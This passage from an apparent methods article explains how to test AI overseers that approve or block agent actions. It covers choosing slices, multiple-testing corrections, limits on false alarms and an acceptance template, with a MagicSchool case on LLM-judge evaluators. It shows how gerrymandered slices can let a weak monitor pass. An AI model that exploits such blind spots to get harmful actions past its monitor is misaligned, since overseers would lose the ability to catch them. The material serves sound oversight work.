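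An interval method can have good average coverage and still miss the true value too often in some conditions. For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares methods for tests with fewer than 100 cases, reports each method's worst-case coverage.

### Choosing slices to get a result

A tester who is free to choose slices can make any imperfect overseer fail. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that someone can always define a group, after the fact, as the people a classifier got wrong. Similarly, a slice containing only B's one irreversible miss would give B a miss rate of 100%.

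The choice of slices can also let a bad overseer pass. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that selects only black men and white women. It selects half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. Similarly, suppose harmful actions are split evenly between test and live systems, and within each, between clear and vague requests. An overseer misses 36% of those on live systems after vague requests and catches all the others. Its miss rate is 18% on live systems and 18% after vague requests, so it meets a 20% ceiling on both.

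The tester should therefore fix the slices before seeing any verdicts, give a reason for each, and set a minimum slice size. A good reason might be a type of harm or a weakness found in earlier tests. The tester should define each slice using only facts about the action and its context, so that another person could sort the cases without knowing the overseer's verdicts. If two risky properties often occur together, their combination should have its own slice.

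The minimum size matters more than the number of slices. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove error bounds for models that have to do well on many groups. Leaving out constants, the margin for a group grows with

√(log(number of groups) / number of cases in the group)

when there is only one candidate model. By this formula, going from 20 slices to 400 widens the margins by about 41%, and so does halving the number of cases in each slice.

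Slices found by automatic search need particular caution. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, found that dividing data into too many clusters can create spurious groups and make worst-case results unstable and too pessimistic. Chance alone can have this effect, because sampling noise inflates many measures of the gaps between groups (*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, 2022). If an overseer misses exactly 10% of harmful actions in each of 20 slices, and the tester labels 50 harmful actions per slice, the measured miss rate in the worst slice will average about 18.5%. This is another reason to measure a suspicious slice again on new cases.

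### Testing many slices at once

The effect of testing many slices depends on whether the tester requires proof of failure or proof of success. Suppose the overseer's true error rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 slices, and the tester fails it if the lower confidence bound on its error rate in any slice is above the limit. If each test has a 5% chance of a wrong failure and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one wrong failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

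The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 20 slices, giving each 0.25%. The tester then declares a failure only if the p-value, the probability of results at least as bad if the true rate were at the limit, is below 0.25%. A still fails, because 8 or more misses in 10 would occur only 0.008% of the time if the true miss rate were 20%.

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, also describes the less strict Holm procedure. For 20 slices, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Only the slices before that point count as failures.

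If the overseer has to prove that it meets every limit, the tester does not need to correct for running several tests. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) gives the example of upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer can wrongly accept fabric that falls short of one standard only if it passes the test for that standard, and if each test is run at the 5% level, the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding more tests cannot raise this chance.

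The disadvantage of requiring an overseer to pass every slice is that good overseers fail more often. The FDA calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of success on both. An overseer with a true miss rate of 10% in each of 20 slices, tested on 100 harmful actions per slice against a 20% ceiling, would pass every slice only about 7% of the time. With 200 per slice, it would pass about 80% of the time. The FDA does not allow drug companies to compensate by relaxing the confidence level for each measure. A tester should likewise keep the confidence level and use larger samples or name fewer slices.

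Sometimes the aim is to find slices worth investigating. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide methods for flagging groups on which a model does badly and certifying groups on which it does well enough. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether each group exceeds a set tolerance and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. That is reasonable for a list of slices to check, since a false flag only leads to some extra labelling.

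### Keeping false alarms within limits

A strict limit on misses can overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. The company's "evaluators" are model judges that each check the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as harmful content or a mathematical error, and flag cases for analysts. On 2,482 test cases, 21 evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct.

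The team rewrote many of the evaluators' instructions to count only clear, serious failures, and chose the best model for each evaluator. It also had 16 of the 21 evaluators judge a case up to five times and flag it only if every run found a failure. Flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators also caught every case in a separate set of severe failures, whereas one had caught only 73% of its severe cases before the changes. A developer who can improve the overseer as well as move its threshold can therefore sometimes reduce both false alarms and misses.

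The evidence about misses is weaker than the evidence about false alarms. Each evaluator had only 12 to 79 severe cases, and for one that caught 12 of 12, the 95% interval for its detection rate goes down to 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues wrote these cases to be unmistakable and dropped borderline ones, which a unanimous vote is most likely to miss. If each of five independent runs catches a borderline failure 80% of the time, all five catch it only 33% of the time. They accept such misses for a system that helps staff improve the product, but say this would be wrong for one that moderates content as users see it. They also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so the number of flags on new cases may be higher.

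Their selection rule is a useful model for an acceptance rule. An evaluator for a critical failure had to catch every severe case of that failure, while evaluators for other failures could miss a few. Among versions that met this condition, the team preferred the one with the fewest flags, then the cheapest. Fewer false alarms therefore could not make up for missing a severe case of a critical failure. An acceptance rule can keep this order but should require an upper bound on the miss rate, because a perfect score on 12 cases is weak evidence that the rate is low.

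The combined rule sets a separate limit on false alarms, and the overseer has to meet it at the same threshold as the limits on misses. If no threshold meets them all, the developer needs a better overseer or a narrower use for the current one. Five other evaluators at MagicSchool still flagged 2% to 21% of the test cases after similar changes, and the team did not deploy those versions.

### What the average floor adds

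Raising the minimum average accuracy would not help, because at 99.5%, A would pass and B would fail. The FDA warns of a similar problem in trials that combine heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one measure. The combined result can improve while the most important part gets worse, so researchers should always examine the parts separately.

If the named slices cover all the traffic, the limits on their error rates make a minimum average accuracy almost redundant. At a base rate of 1%, with false alarms limited to 2% and misses to 20%, average accuracy cannot fall below 1 − (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 20%) = 97.8%.

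The floor on average accuracy is more useful when the named slices cover only part of the traffic, as they usually do. Suppose the overseer starts to block harmless commands in a programming language that no slice covers. If those commands make up 5% of all actions, average accuracy falls by up to five points, which can breach the floor. Rare actions that could do serious harm still need slices of their own.

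### A template

Acceptance applies only to one version of an overseer and one kind of traffic. A change to the overseer's underlying model can alter its verdicts. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent considerable time confirming that the judge had changed, not the quality of the answers.

A miss in use should lead to a review but not always to withdrawal, since an overseer that passed under a 20% ceiling will miss some harmful actions. If the miss suggests a new slice, the tester should measure the overseer on that slice using only new cases.

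The template below applies the combined rule to B, assuming the tester has extended the irreversible slice to 100 cases. Before the test begins, the tester fills in everything except the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overseer | Model version, instructions and threshold |
| Use | The agent, its tasks and the actions the overseer may approve |
| Slices | Definition, reason and minimum size for each |
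| Labels | Two experts who cannot see the overseer's verdicts, and a third who settles disagreements; undetermined cases count as errors |
| Samples | Random actions for the average and false alarms; extra harmful actions for small slices, with their source |
| Bounds | One-sided 95%, exact method; no correction, because every limit must be met |
| Decision | Accept if every upper bound is below its limit; reject if any lower bound is above its limit; otherwise extend the sample as planned |
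| Reopen if | The agent, overseer or permissions change; the mix of traffic shifts; someone finds a serious miss in use; or a set date passes |

| Slice | Reason | Errors / cases | Upper bound | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | Errors outside the named slices | 160 / 10,000 | 1.8% | 2% | Pass |
| Acceptable actions | Delays, and users who stop reading warnings | 150 / 9,900 | 1.7% | 2% | Pass |
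| Reversible harms | Hours of repair work | 9 / 90 | 17% | 20% | Pass |
| Irreversible harms | Permanent loss | 10 / 100 | 16% | 20% | Pass |
| **Decision** | | | | | **Accept** |
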